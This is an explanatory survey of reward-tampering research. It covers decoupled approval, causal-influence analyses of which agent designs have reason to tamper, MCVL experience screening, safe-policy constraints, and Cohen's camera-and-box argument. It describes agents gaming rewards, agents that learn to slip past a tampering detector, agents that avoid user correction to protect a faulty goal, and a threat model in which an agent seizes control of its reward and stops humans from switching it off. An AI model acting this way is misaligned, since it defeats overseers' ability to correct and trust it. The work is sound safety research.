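Suppose a robot can sweep, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates 0. Tampering adds 10 to the rating the robot receives at that step. At first the robot does each half the time.

| Action that the rating is about | Average rating if the robot asks about the action it takes | Average rating if it asks about an independent action |
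|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |
| Tamper | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

In the first case, the robot learns to tamper. In the second, tampering raises both ratings equally, so sweeping still rates 1 higher. Uesato and colleagues prove that for policy-gradient learning, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, the average update is the same as it would be without tampering. They also prove that an agent using a version of Q-learning with a separate entry for every state and action eventually ranks actions as the supervisor does.

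Both proofs assume that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, whatever the robot asks about. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. Suppose tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering itself, as when a robot persuades its supervisor that tampering is a good idea. If the robot tampers half the time, tampering gets an average rating of 5 and sweeping gets 1, so the robot learns to tamper even with decoupled questions. If it tampers only 5% of the time, tampering gets 0.5, which is less than sweeping gets, and the robot learns to stop. Uesato and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that a guarantee might still hold if such actions are rare enough to begin with.

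Their experiments used the apple task and counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback was ever wrong by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
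| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

An agent whose rewards did not depend on the blocks still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so this is roughly the rate of accidents. The better decoupled agent matched this rate. But most of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from approval alone, because an agent that doesn't plan ahead has no reason to walk across the room to reach a block. The approval agents mostly gathered apples, and tampered when this took them past a block. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering, and it would matter more in a task where an agent could tamper with a single action, such as sending an email.

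A tampering detector can fail once an agent is trained against it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering, which it did almost perfectly on an agent it had not been trained on. They then penalised the agent according to the detector's output and ended the episode when the detector put the probability of tampering above 50%. Over time, the agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering this cutoff. Decoupled approval does not depend on recognising tampering, and the supervisor in these experiments did not try to recognise it.

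That supervisor was also a neural network, which had already learned the task from secure rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge the long-term effects of actions without such training. Decoupling makes this harder because the supervisor must imagine what would have followed from an action the agent never took. The agents also needed about 100 million steps of experience, far more than people could rate. Uesato and colleagues leave both problems to future work, as well as whether an agent that had learned not to tamper in training would behave the same way in new situations.

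## Rocks and diamonds: which designs have a reason to tamper

The REALab researchers had to train each agent to find out whether it would tamper, but Everitt and colleagues tried to tell from an agent's design alone. For each design, they drew a diagram of what can affect what and checked whether tampering could help the agent get more of what it maximises. They considered agents that change their reward function and agents that falsify the information going into it, as in the delusion box.

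### Paths from actions to rewards

A causal influence diagram is a network of variables joined by arrows. Some variables are the agent's decisions, some are the rewards it maximises, and the rest describe the world. An arrow from A to B means that A can directly affect B, except that an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. A diagram of the cleaning robot would contain two paths from its action to its reward:

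action → floor → reward

action → scoring program → reward

The designers want the robot to raise its reward by changing what is on the floor. But it can also do so by changing the scoring program, so it might tamper with the program instead.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines precisely when an agent has a reason to control a variable. In one of its examples, a system recommends posts to maximise clicks. Political posts polarise the user, while neutral posts leave the user calm. A polarised user clicks on a political post with probability 0.8. A calm user clicks on a political post with probability 0.5 and on a neutral one with probability 0.6. The best policy is to show political posts, since 0.8 is more than 0.6. If the user stayed calm despite seeing political posts, the probability would be only 0.5, so the system benefits from influencing the user's opinions.

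In general, let U be the agent's utility, X a variable, and d a decision the agent could have made instead. The agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on X if, for some d,

E[U, with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

whichever optimal policy the agent follows. Everything except X, and whatever X affects, stays as it is under the agent's actual decision.

By the central theorem, a diagram with one decision allows this incentive exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through X to the utility. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility. In both cases the two averages are equal, so the incentive is absent.

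A diagram can rule out a reason to tamper, but it cannot prove that an agent has one. When the path exists, the theorem guarantees only that some set of probabilities on the same diagram would produce the incentive. For example, if polarised and calm users clicked equally often, the path through opinions would remain, but the system would have no reason to use it.

The diagram also suggests a remedy, which is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The system would then compare 0.5 with 0.6 and show neutral posts. It might still change opinions as a side effect, and the definition does not cover side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that similar path criteria apply to intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy.

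Proving that an agent will tamper requires assumptions about the size of the rewards. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) assumes that an agent can permanently set its reward to a value higher than any genuine reward, and proves that an optimal reward maximiser will do so whenever it can, whatever it believes about its environment. For example, if genuine rewards never exceed 1, the altered reward is 2, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, then altering the reward is worth at least 18 and never altering it is worth at most 10.

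### A grid with a faulty reward function

Everitt and colleagues illustrate their designs with a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it receives

reward = θ(diamond) × diamonds in the goal area + θ(rock) × rocks in the goal area

The two parameters are each +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so θ(diamond) should be +1 and θ(rock) should be −1. Both start with the wrong sign. If the agent steps on the user's tile, the user corrects both parameters. Each parameter also has its own tile, and the agent flips that parameter's sign by stepping there.

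The designers don't want the agent to walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles. They have to state these conditions separately because an ordinary Markov decision process doesn't specify which part of the world is the reward function or which changes to it are legitimate.

The map has one diamond and two rocks. Under the original parameters, a standard reinforcement learner could gather the rocks and receive a reward of 2 per step. If it changes both parameters to +1, it can gather all three objects and receive 3.

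### Judging the future by the current reward function

Let sₜ be the state at step t, and θₜ the reward function then in force. At step k, the standard learner maximises the expected value of

Σ R(sₜ; θₜ), summing over later steps t

Everitt and colleagues trace an alternative to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The agent scores every future state with the reward function it has now:

Σ R(sₜ; θₖ), summing over later steps t

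This is called current-reward-function optimisation, a form of current-utility optimisation. The agent cannot tamper with θₖ, because that function is already in place when it acts. However, the agent must apply its reward function to imagined states, whereas an ordinary learner receives a reward after each action.

The formula does not specify what the agent expects to do after its reward function changes. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two versions of the agent. One plans for such changes, like the realistic agent described earlier. It predicts that if it passes the user, it will later gather the diamond, which is worth −1 by its current function. If it avoids the user, it will gather both rocks, which are worth 2 in total, so it takes the longer route. It also leaves the parameter tiles alone, because changing them to reward diamonds would lead it to gather the diamond as well as the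 rocks, reducing the total to 1.

The other version assumes it will keep gathering rocks even if its reward function changes, so it predicts no loss from meeting the user. On this map, the shortest route to the rocks goes through the user's tile. The agent takes that route, receives the corrected reward function, replans, and gathers the diamond.

The table shows the rewards per step once each agent has finished moving objects.

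| Agent | Objects in the goal area | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | One diamond, two rocks | 3 | −1 |
| Current function, plans for changes | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current function, ignores changes | One diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that does not tamper but avoids correction does even worse than the one that tampers, because it protects a function that was wrong from the start.

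The agent that ignores changes succeeds partly because of where the user stands. It has no reason to avoid the user or to look for them, so if the user stood in a far corner, the agent would gather rocks indefinitely. It is also indifferent to the parameter tiles and would step on one that lay on its shortest route.

These results are deductions about optimal agents, but Everitt, Kumar and Hutter also describe a small experiment on an earlier version of the grid in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. The reward function was correct at first, but the agent could change it by pushing a word, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. There were more rocks than diamonds, so a standard learner soon learned to get more reward by pushing the word and collecting rocks. The other agent learned separate values for rocks and diamonds, and maximised whichever one the current reward function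 specified. It did not tamper, and although it received less reward than the standard learner, it was much better at collecting diamonds.

Because the reward function was correct from the start, this experiment did not test whether either agent would accept a correction. The agent also had a separate estimate for each of the two goals that the function could specify, and designers could not provide one for every possible goal. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* later implemented current-utility optimisation in more general trained agents.

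Everitt and colleagues also cite analyses suggesting that common learning methods may already behave like one version or the other. Q-learning values an action as if the best action will follow, so it may ignore changes to later behaviour. SARSA learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, so some variants may plan for such changes.

### What the agent that ignores changes will not do

An earlier version of the paper distinguishes weak and strong corrigibility. A weakly corrigible agent has no incentive to stop the user from updating its goal. A strongly corrigible agent also has an incentive to keep such updates possible, for example by repairing a broken communication channel, and to avoid changes that would be hard to reverse if the user later objected.

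The agent that ignores changes is only weakly corrigible. If it can start a diamond-making process that nobody will be able to stop, it will do so even when it knows that the user will soon want no more diamonds, because its current function rewards diamonds. It is also unlikely to protect its reward function from accidents, whereas the agent that plans for changes would. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the better choice depends on whether protection from accidents matters more than the user's ability to make corrections.

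### Three assumptions

Both results depend on how the reward function is connected to the rest of the world. Everitt and colleagues assume that the function is private, uninformative and state-based. Under all three assumptions, the agent that plans for changes has no reason to influence its reward function except to preserve it. The agent that ignores changes has no reason to influence it at all, and this result requires only that the function be private and state-based.

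A private reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can read the function, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Suppose a supplier will sell to a robot only if the robot's reward function penalises late payment. The robot may add the penalty to get the goods. A robot that ignores how the change will affect its later behaviour may be especially willing to do so, because it assumes that it can still pay late.

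An uninformative reward function gives the agent no information about how the world will change. If the function is informative, an agent that plans for changes to it may alter it to learn something useful from the user's reaction. An agent that ignores such changes can avoid this problem by assuming that it will not observe its later reward functions.

With a state-based reward function, the reward for a step depends on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in use at that step. A function that gave −1 whenever someone had replaced it would violate this assumption, and either agent would then have a reason to guard its function, because a replacement would directly lower its score.

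Everitt and colleagues accept that many real settings will not fully satisfy these assumptions. The assumptions are still useful because they give designers specific conditions to check. For example, a company that publishes its robot's reward function no longer meets the privacy assumption.

### Learning what the user intended

The two agents above serve whatever reward function they currently have. Everitt and colleagues also describe two designs that plan for corrections without resisting them. Both use what Armstrong and colleagues call uninfluenceable learning, in which the agent can learn what the reward function is but cannot change it.

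In direct learning, the agent maximises R(sₜ; θ*), where θ* is the reward function the user intends. The agent never observes θ*, but it treats what the user says or does as evidence about it. Its actions cannot change θ*, because the user's intentions are already settled. It can influence the evidence, but the evidence affects the reward only by informing the agent's later decisions, so the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative.

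On the grid, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers the diamond. It would visit even a user in a far corner, provided the information was worth the trip.

The earlier version of the paper has a related example with two advisers: an expert who tells the truth about what the user wants, and a fool who always answers "rocks". The expert has already said "diamonds", and the agent has two actions left. An attempt to gather a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, and an attempt to gather a rock always succeeds. A standard learner gets a reward of 1 whenever it gathers what the latest answer named. Trying twice for a diamond has an expected value of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while asking the fool and then gathering a rock is worth 1, so the standard learner asks the fool. A direct learner that knows the fool's answer is uninformative gives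 this plan a value of 0 and looks for diamonds.

That knowledge has to come from the designers, because the agent never observes θ* and so can't check how often an adviser is right about it. Suppose the designers mistakenly tell an agent with no other evidence that the fool's answers are independent and right 90% of the time. After the fool answers "rocks" twice, the odds in favour of rocks are 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, and the agent is about 99% sure. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, designers can derive these probabilities by assuming that the user acts more or less rationally, but this assumption may fail for evidence that the agent has corrupted.

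A direct learner must account for what it would learn in each imagined future when it scores that future. A programmer might naturally have it score every future with its current best estimate of θ* instead, but that produces a different agent, which ignores later changes to its estimate and so has no reason to ask.

### What the reward function would have become

With the counterfactual design, the designers don't have to specify how evidence relates to the user's intentions. They choose a safe policy, which the agent does not optimise and which should have little influence on the user. The agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed this policy, and uses the predicted function to judge its actual actions.

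On the grid, the safe policy could be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that its reward function would have rewarded diamonds if it had followed this policy, so it gathers the diamond. Flipping the parameters wouldn't help the agent, because that would change the actual reward function and not the hypothetical one.

This design compares the actual history with a hypothetical one, which Hibbard's rule about changing people did not do. The newspaper article that made an innocent robot look manipulative would appear in both.

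The choice of safe policy is critical, however. If the safe policy on the grid were to stand still, the agent would never meet the user, and the hypothetical function would go on rewarding rocks, so the agent would gather them. To make the prediction, the agent must also be able to learn causal relationships that would still hold under the safe policy. An agent might predict well how a user will respond to a brief visit, but not how that user's opinions would have developed over ten years without it.

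Both learning designs leave the agent with a reason to seek information, possibly by forcefully interrogating the user. Both can also require a lot of computation. Everitt and colleagues suggest building such an agent to ignore any changes to its learning process. It would then have no reason to stop the user from replacing a process that caused trouble.

### Falsifying what the reward function receives

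An agent with a perfectly secure reward function may still tamper with its observations. Everitt and colleagues model this with a second grid, where the agent sees only the four tiles above it and to its right. Its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond that stays in the agent's view wherever it goes. Trying to add a fifth removes all the fakes. A standard learner gets the highest reward by filling all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and going to the goal area.

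Using the current reward function does not help, because it would also count the fakes. A similar remedy would be to judge future states by how the camera works today. The earlier version of the paper explains why this is harder. The reward function is usually a program on a nearby computer, so designers can give the agent access to it. The process by which the world produces a camera image is much more complex and outside their control.

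Everitt and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to compute the reward from the complete history of actions and observations, which shows when the agent has stepped on the special tile. If some fixed policy reliably completes the task, a suitable reward function must exist, because it could reward the agent for following that policy. On the second grid, it would reward the agent for going up, then right, and then stopping. They acknowledge that such a reward function is impractical, because designers who knew the policy could program it directly. Designers need a function that rewards success however the agent achieves it.

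The other solution, Hibbard's, makes the reward depend on the agent's belief state, which summarises the parts of its history that it uses to predict future observations. The agent then uses observations only to keep its beliefs accurate.

This works only if the belief state represents progress on the task, and a model trained for prediction may not learn to represent that. On the second grid, the agent can always clear its view again, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps it predict what it will see.

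The reward function must also interpret beliefs correctly. Suppose a robot thinks the floor is clean with probability 0.6, and its camera is right 90% of the time. If it looks, it will see "clean" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and its belief will then rise to 0.93. If it sees "dirty" instead, its belief will fall to 0.14. If it covers the camera, its belief will stay at 0.6.

| How the reward depends on the belief | Expected reward if it looks | Expected reward if it covers the camera |
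|---|---|---|
| Equal to the probability that the floor is clean | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 if the probability is at least 0.9, otherwise 0 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 1 if the probability is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.58 | 1 |

The first row corresponds to Hibbard's formula, so the robot gains nothing by covering the camera. The second row follows a suggestion by Everitt and colleagues that the function give a reward only when the agent has clearly completed the task, which encourages the robot to look. In the last row, the reward function treats a weak belief as a certainty, so the robot has a reason to avoid finding out the truth even though its beliefs are accurate.

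### How this extends Hibbard's result

Everitt and colleagues remark that Hibbard showed his result only in specific cases. In both of his small worlds, the agent could not affect the environment. The diagrams cover any environment with the same arrows, including environments the agent can change over many steps. But the diagrams do not solve the problem of matching a goal to a learned model, since the results assume that the reward function can take the agent's beliefs as input.

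Everitt and colleagues also consider how an agent might respond when further learning changes its model, since its goal may no longer fit the new model. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and its replacement represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function that reads the first number would then reward the robot for making the floor dirty.

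An agent that plans for changes to its model may try to preserve the model, or to ensure that its reward function changes with the model, so it might resist learning. An agent that ignores these changes has no reason to interfere with them, as long as its reward function stays fixed and its model is private. Hibbard's agent seems closer to the second kind, because it uses its current model to judge every future, including its own later choices. It would not resist an update, but it also wouldn't prepare for one that made its reward function interpret its beliefs incorrectly.

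These results treat the model and the program that chooses actions as parts of a single agent. In practice, a program that searches for good policies inside a learned model may find policies that score well only because the model is wrong. The earlier version of the paper describes the search program as exploiting the model as if it were part of its environment. Everitt and colleagues think this failure may be less dangerous than the others, because a policy that depends on errors in the model usually won't work in the real world.

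## Screening experience by current values: a test in trained agents

Most results on current-utility optimisation concern ideal agents that decide whether to rewrite their utility functions. A trained agent changes as it learns, because each experience can alter what it expects to be rewarding. If a cleaning robot happens to get a reward of 1 while its camera is covered, training on that experience may teach it to cover the camera again.

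In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski therefore treat each new experience as a proposed change to the agent. Their method predicts how the agent would behave after learning from the experience and scores that behaviour by the agent's current values. The agent learns from the experience only if the score does not fall.

### How the screening works

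The method, MCVL for short, works with agents that store their experiences in a memory and train on random samples from it. Each experience consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The agent has a value function Q, which estimates the discounted reward that will follow an action, and MCVL adds a reward model R, which predicts the reward for a single step. Both start from data that contain no tampering. When a new experience arrives, MCVL does the following:

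1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains them for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It runs both copies from the same starting states for n steps and scores each run, with R and Q frozen as they are in the live agent:

   score = Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ), summing over steps t from 0 to n − 1

3. If the copy trained with the experience has at least as high an average score, MCVL stores the experience. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the task.

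Box Moving is a small gridworld designed to show this at work. The agent walks up and down a corridor, stepping on arrows that push a box up or down, and its task is to push the box up. A faulty tile at the bottom also gives a reward of 5. A copy of the agent trained on that reward keeps returning to the tile and pushes the box down on the way. The frozen reward model's training data had no examples of the tile giving a reward, so this copy scores lower and MCVL discards the experience. In a control version, where the agent can collect the 5 and still push the box up, MCVL admitted all the experience.

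With the usual gridworld settings, one check takes 10,000 training updates and 1,200 simulated steps. MCVL therefore runs a check only when the reward differs from the model's prediction by at least 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1.

MCVL resembles the realistic agent described earlier, but it screens what the agent learns rather than its actions, so the robot has already covered its camera by the time a check begins.

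### The 2ε margin

Suppose every score is within ε of the policy's true value, meaning the discounted true reward the policy would earn. Opryshko and colleagues prove that MCVL then rejects any experience that would lower the true value by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε.

For example, suppose ε is 3 and the copy trained without the experience has a true value of 50, so its score is at least 47. If the copy trained with it has a true value of 43, that copy's score is at most 46, and MCVL rejects the experience. If its true value is 45, its score could be as high as 48, so MCVL might admit the experience even though it lowers the true value by 5.

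The size of ε depends on the largest error x that the reward model makes in any state, and the largest error y in the value function. If the simulated runs are accurate,

ε ≤ x (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + y γⁿ

The gridworld experiments mostly used γ = 0.95 and n = 30, which makes ε about 15.7x + 0.21y. Rewards lay between −1 and 1, so true values lay between −20 and 20. With x = 0.01 and y = 1, the margin 2ε is about 0.74, which is small compared with this range. But if the reward model is wrong by 1 in even one state, the margin grows to about 32 and the guarantee rules out very little.

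The researchers expect the real margin to be smaller, because both copies are scored by the same frozen evaluator and many of its errors should cancel. But the bound covers only one experience at a time, and the evaluator keeps learning from the experiences MCVL accepts, so small losses could add up.

### Seven tasks

The researchers tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three simulated robots. Two of the gridworlds, Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering, come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), and a third is a version of the rocks-and-diamonds world.

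| Task | What the designers want | How the agent can get reward without it |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Push the box up | Step on the faulty tile |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a forbidden tile | Cross the tile when no supervisor is there to penalise it |
| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | Use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Collect diamonds, not rocks | Flip a switch that makes rocks pay 10 |
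| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Hold the arm in a small region for 15 steps, which pays 50 |
| Ant | Walk forward on four legs | Hit the ground hard at speed, which overloads a sensor |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward | Run with the front end very low, which misleads a speed sensor |

For each gridworld, the clean data came from a version where the agent could not cheat. For the robots, the researchers used data from random movements, which almost never triggered the false rewards.

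They ran each task with ten random seeds. The ordinary learners pursued the false rewards. MCVL ended up performing about as well as an agent trained on the true reward in all seven tasks, although its average on HalfCheetah was slightly lower. On the robot tasks it also did much better than an agent that stopped learning after the clean data, so it had kept learning useful behavior after that point.

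### How much the screening adds

The simplest way to preserve an agent's current values is to stop updating them. The researchers tried this by freezing the reward model after training it on the clean data, then training the agent on the model's predictions without screening. In five of the seven tasks, this agent did as well as one trained on the true reward.

The frozen model failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where nine of the ten runs ended below the worst run trained on the true reward. It had not captured the true reward in that task. In one Ant run, the agent found behaviour for which the model predicted far more reward than any policy could earn, while the agent's true performance collapsed. The frozen model also failed in Tomato Watering, but that comparison is unfair because MCVL had extra help. Most of the good performance in these experiments therefore probably came from the clean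 data, and the clearest evidence for the screening itself comes from one task.

The researchers used Box Moving to test other parts of the design. MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner with no clean data, but with 300 steps of clean training it avoided the faulty tile with every seed, even though most of the agents had not yet learned the best way to push the box.

Discarding every experience with a surprising reward was safe, but the agent also lost useful information. Comparing the agent before and after a single update did not reliably prevent cheating, because one update barely changes behaviour. By the time behaviour does change, the evaluator has already learned to favour the false reward. Training the two copies for a long time shows how an experience would change behaviour while the evaluator can still recognise the problem.

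The extra computation was substantial but not prohibitive. Training took 1.8 times as long on Reacher, 3.0 times on Ant and 4.2 times on HalfCheetah.

### The tomatoes and the bucket

Leike and colleagues point out that Tomato Watering is close to a delusion box. The agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, and at each step every watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. If the agent puts a bucket over its head, all the tomatoes look watered.

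At first, MCVL could not prevent this. In the other tasks, the two copies ran in the simulator, and the reward model scored the resulting states. Here the simulator also reproduces the illusion, so a copy standing under the bucket appears to have a perfect garden, and the frozen reward model scores it as perfect. MCVL worked only when the researchers gave it a model that tracked the real state of the tomatoes.

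Suppose there are ten tomatoes, all watered at the start of a 30-step run. We ignore discounting and assume that a diligent agent keeps nine of them watered on average.

| What the model predicts | Score for watering | Score for standing under the bucket |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent would see | 270 | 300 |
| The real state of the tomatoes | 270 | 194 |

The same reward function, used in both rows, favours the bucket when applied to predicted observations and watering when applied to predicted states. This result agrees with the central claim behind Hibbard's model-based utility functions and with Everitt and colleagues' analysis, in which an agent that judges the future by its current reward function can still falsify that function's inputs.

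However, the researchers supplied the part that Hibbard's agent would have to learn. They also avoided the problem of matching a goal to a learned model, because real and observed tomatoes have the same format in this gridworld and the reward model could take either as input. Leike and colleagues ask how an agent is supposed to know that the bucket isn't an ingenious sprinkler. An agent could find out by removing the bucket and looking, much as the agent in Hibbard's first world learned about its box, but this experiment did not test that.

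Language models can show the same gap between apparent and real success. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of these gridworlds to several models without explaining the tasks. In Tomato Watering, GPT-5-mini had an average observed reward of 13.26 and a true reward of 3.41. This gap is weak evidence of deliberate cheating. The highest possible observed reward was about 55, and an agent that stayed under the bucket would have come much closer to it.

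### What the screening cannot reject

MCVL cannot reject a false reward if its evaluator already gives a high score to the behaviour that produces it. In the boat-racing game, where an agent circled in a lagoon hitting targets, the clean data would include rewards for hitting targets. The reward model would learn to assign reward to those hits, and MCVL would admit experiences that led to endless circling. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and regard the method as a complement to better reward design.

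MCVL might also reject a correction, as a realistic agent would, because behaviour learned from the corrected reward could score worse under the old values. The researchers warn that a badly calibrated evaluator can entrench bad preferences.

Clean data may also be hard to get. The designers had to know about the bucket to build a gridworld without it. Collecting data from random movements avoids this requirement, but only when the agent is unlikely to find the false reward by chance. Even with clean data, rejection became less reliable when the full task looked different from the clean version. In Absent Supervisor, drawing ten supervisors instead of one made rejection less reliable, even though only the picture changed.

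The threshold that saves computation also leaves a gap, because an agent that raised its reward by less than 0.05 at a time would never trigger a check. This is a realistic concern, since an agent in REALab learned to move its reward blocks a little at a time and often escaped a tampering detector. Designers can set the threshold to zero, but this requires checking every experience.

### Staying close to a safe policy

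A more common safeguard is to penalise the agent for straying from a policy that the designers already trust. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the observed and true rewards have a correlation r in the situations where the safe policy goes. They prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) [gain in observed reward − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the safe policy and in standard deviations of the reward under it. The quantity χ² measures how differently the two policies spend their time:

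χ² = Σ p(x)²/p₀(x) − 1, summing over situations x

Here p(x) is the share of time the agent spends in situation x, and p₀(x) is the safe policy's share.

Suppose r is 0.8 and a robot spends half its time in a storeroom where the safe policy spends 5% of its time, with nothing else changed. Then χ² is about 4.3, and the bound guarantees a true improvement once the observed reward has risen by more than 1.24 standard deviations. If the safe policy spends only 0.1% of its time there, the observed reward has to rise by almost 9.5 standard deviations. If the safe policy never goes there, the bound does not apply.

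The approach worked in Laidlaw and colleagues' version of the tomato world. The best constrained agent had a true reward of 9.17, compared with 5.86 for the safe policy and 2.35 for an agent with no constraint. But they made the safe policy by training on the true reward and then adding 10% random actions, so it was already close to the behaviour they wanted. Designers who don't have the true reward could not make a safe policy this way.

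Opryshko and colleagues used a less helpful safe policy, the one their agent had learned from clean data. They asked whether any penalty strength λ would rank a good policy, trained on the true reward, above both the safe policy and a cheating one. Suppose the observed returns are 10 for the safe policy, 20 for the good one and 100 for the cheating one, and the good policy is at a distance of 5 from the safe policy and the cheating policy at 20. The good policy then beats the safe one only if λ is below 10/5 = 2, and beats the cheating one only if λ is above 80/15, or about 5.3, so no λ meets both conditions.

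In Rocks and Diamonds, the researchers found no suitable penalty for any seed. In Tomato Watering, one existed for between 0% and 30% of seeds, depending on how they measured distance and turned the learned values into policies. In Absent Supervisor, one existed for 40% to 100% of seeds. These figures come from comparing three finished policies. The researchers did not train an agent with the penalty, and such an agent might have found a different policy that was also good.

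Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that agents trained with the earlier method still visited situations the safe policy rarely or never reached, because the network that estimates the difference between the policies had not trained for long enough. They trained that network more thoroughly and optimized their agent for the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation, which improved its worst-case results. But the correlation does not constrain the true reward in situations the safe policy never reaches. The reward there could be arbitrarily bad, so the agent has to avoid those situations even if they offer a better way of doing the task.

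## Whether trained agents come to seek control of their reward

The safeguards above deal with false rewards that an agent finds by accident and might learn to repeat. A more capable agent could work out where its reward comes from and try to control that source. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that sufficiently advanced agents are likely to do this, because an agent cannot tell from its rewards whether its goal is what they measure or the reward signal itself. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued the same year that reward shapes a learner's behavior without necessarily becoming its goal. Researchers have since found some evidence for each view in small agents and language models, but no experiment has fully settled the disagreement.

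### The box and the camera

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits from the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Because the box's number is correct by assumption, the agent cannot go wrong by exploiting errors in it.

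The agent has to learn what produces its reward, and two models fit everything it has seen. The reward equals the number on the box in the "distal" model and the number that reaches the camera in the "proximal" model. The two numbers have always been the same because nothing has come between the box and the camera.

A simple experiment can distinguish the distal model from the proximal model. Suppose the box shows 0.6, and the agent holds a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6, and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, because its designers connected the reward to the camera, so it discards the distal model. No later observation can restore that model, because the reward will always depend on what reaches the camera.

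Ring and Orseau's delusion-box argument began with an agent that maximised its reward. Cohen and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about an agent that treats observations as information about its goal, although that design sounds safer.

Whether the experiment is worthwhile depends largely on how long the agent expects to keep acting. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per step, the agent forgoes five steps of reward to run the experiment, and control of the camera would yield 1 per step afterwards. With 1,000 steps left, honest work is worth 600. Experimenting is worth 995 × (0.6 + 0.4p), where p is the probability that the proximal model is correct, so the agent should experiment if p is above about 0.8%. With ten steps left, experimenting is worth at most 5 and honest work is worth 6, so the agent should not experiment.

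An agent that has settled on the proximal model tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. If it just held up a piece of paper with a 1 on it, or overwrote its own memory so that the reward always read 1, people would notice and switch it off. The agent therefore has to stop anyone from interfering, and Cohen sees no natural point at which it would be secure enough. If more resources could cut the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, it would take them.

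### Six assumptions

Cohen states six assumptions behind this conclusion and describes cases in which several of them fail.

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | Narrow tasks that need no such reasoning |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of information | Agents designed to avoid this, one of which Cohen has constructed |
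| It does not consider the distal model far more plausible from the start | Chess programs |
| Experiments are cheap | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
| Some available course of action would give it lasting control of the reward | Agents whose actions cannot affect anything outside a sealed room |
| It can defeat the people who try to stop it | Agents no more capable than those people |

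The third assumption probably matters most to what the agent will pursue. For a chess program, the distal model is "I get a reward when I win". The proximal model has to include a planet, a computer on it and a record of the game that someone could alter, which makes it so much more complicated that a rational agent would ignore it. But an agent that runs a business already needs to understand cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

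Designers could try to teach the agent that falsified rewards do not count, for instance by covering the camera themselves and pressing a button that marks those rewards as void. The proximal model then becomes "the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which is slightly longer but still fits all the evidence. Cohen thinks designers may be able to make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considers it, and would like researchers to investigate this.

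The fifth and sixth assumptions determine whether the agent can act on its conclusion. In one proposal, Cohen and his colleagues suggest sealing the agent in a room with the person who gives the rewards and ending the task before that person leaves. The agent might still manipulate that person, but it would have no interest in anything that happened after the task ended. A short time horizon would also weaken the fourth assumption, although an agent that cared only about the next hour might try to break the clock that marks the end of the hour. Cohen thinks using other advanced agents as guards would not help much, because a more capable agent could offer to secure their rewards along with its own.

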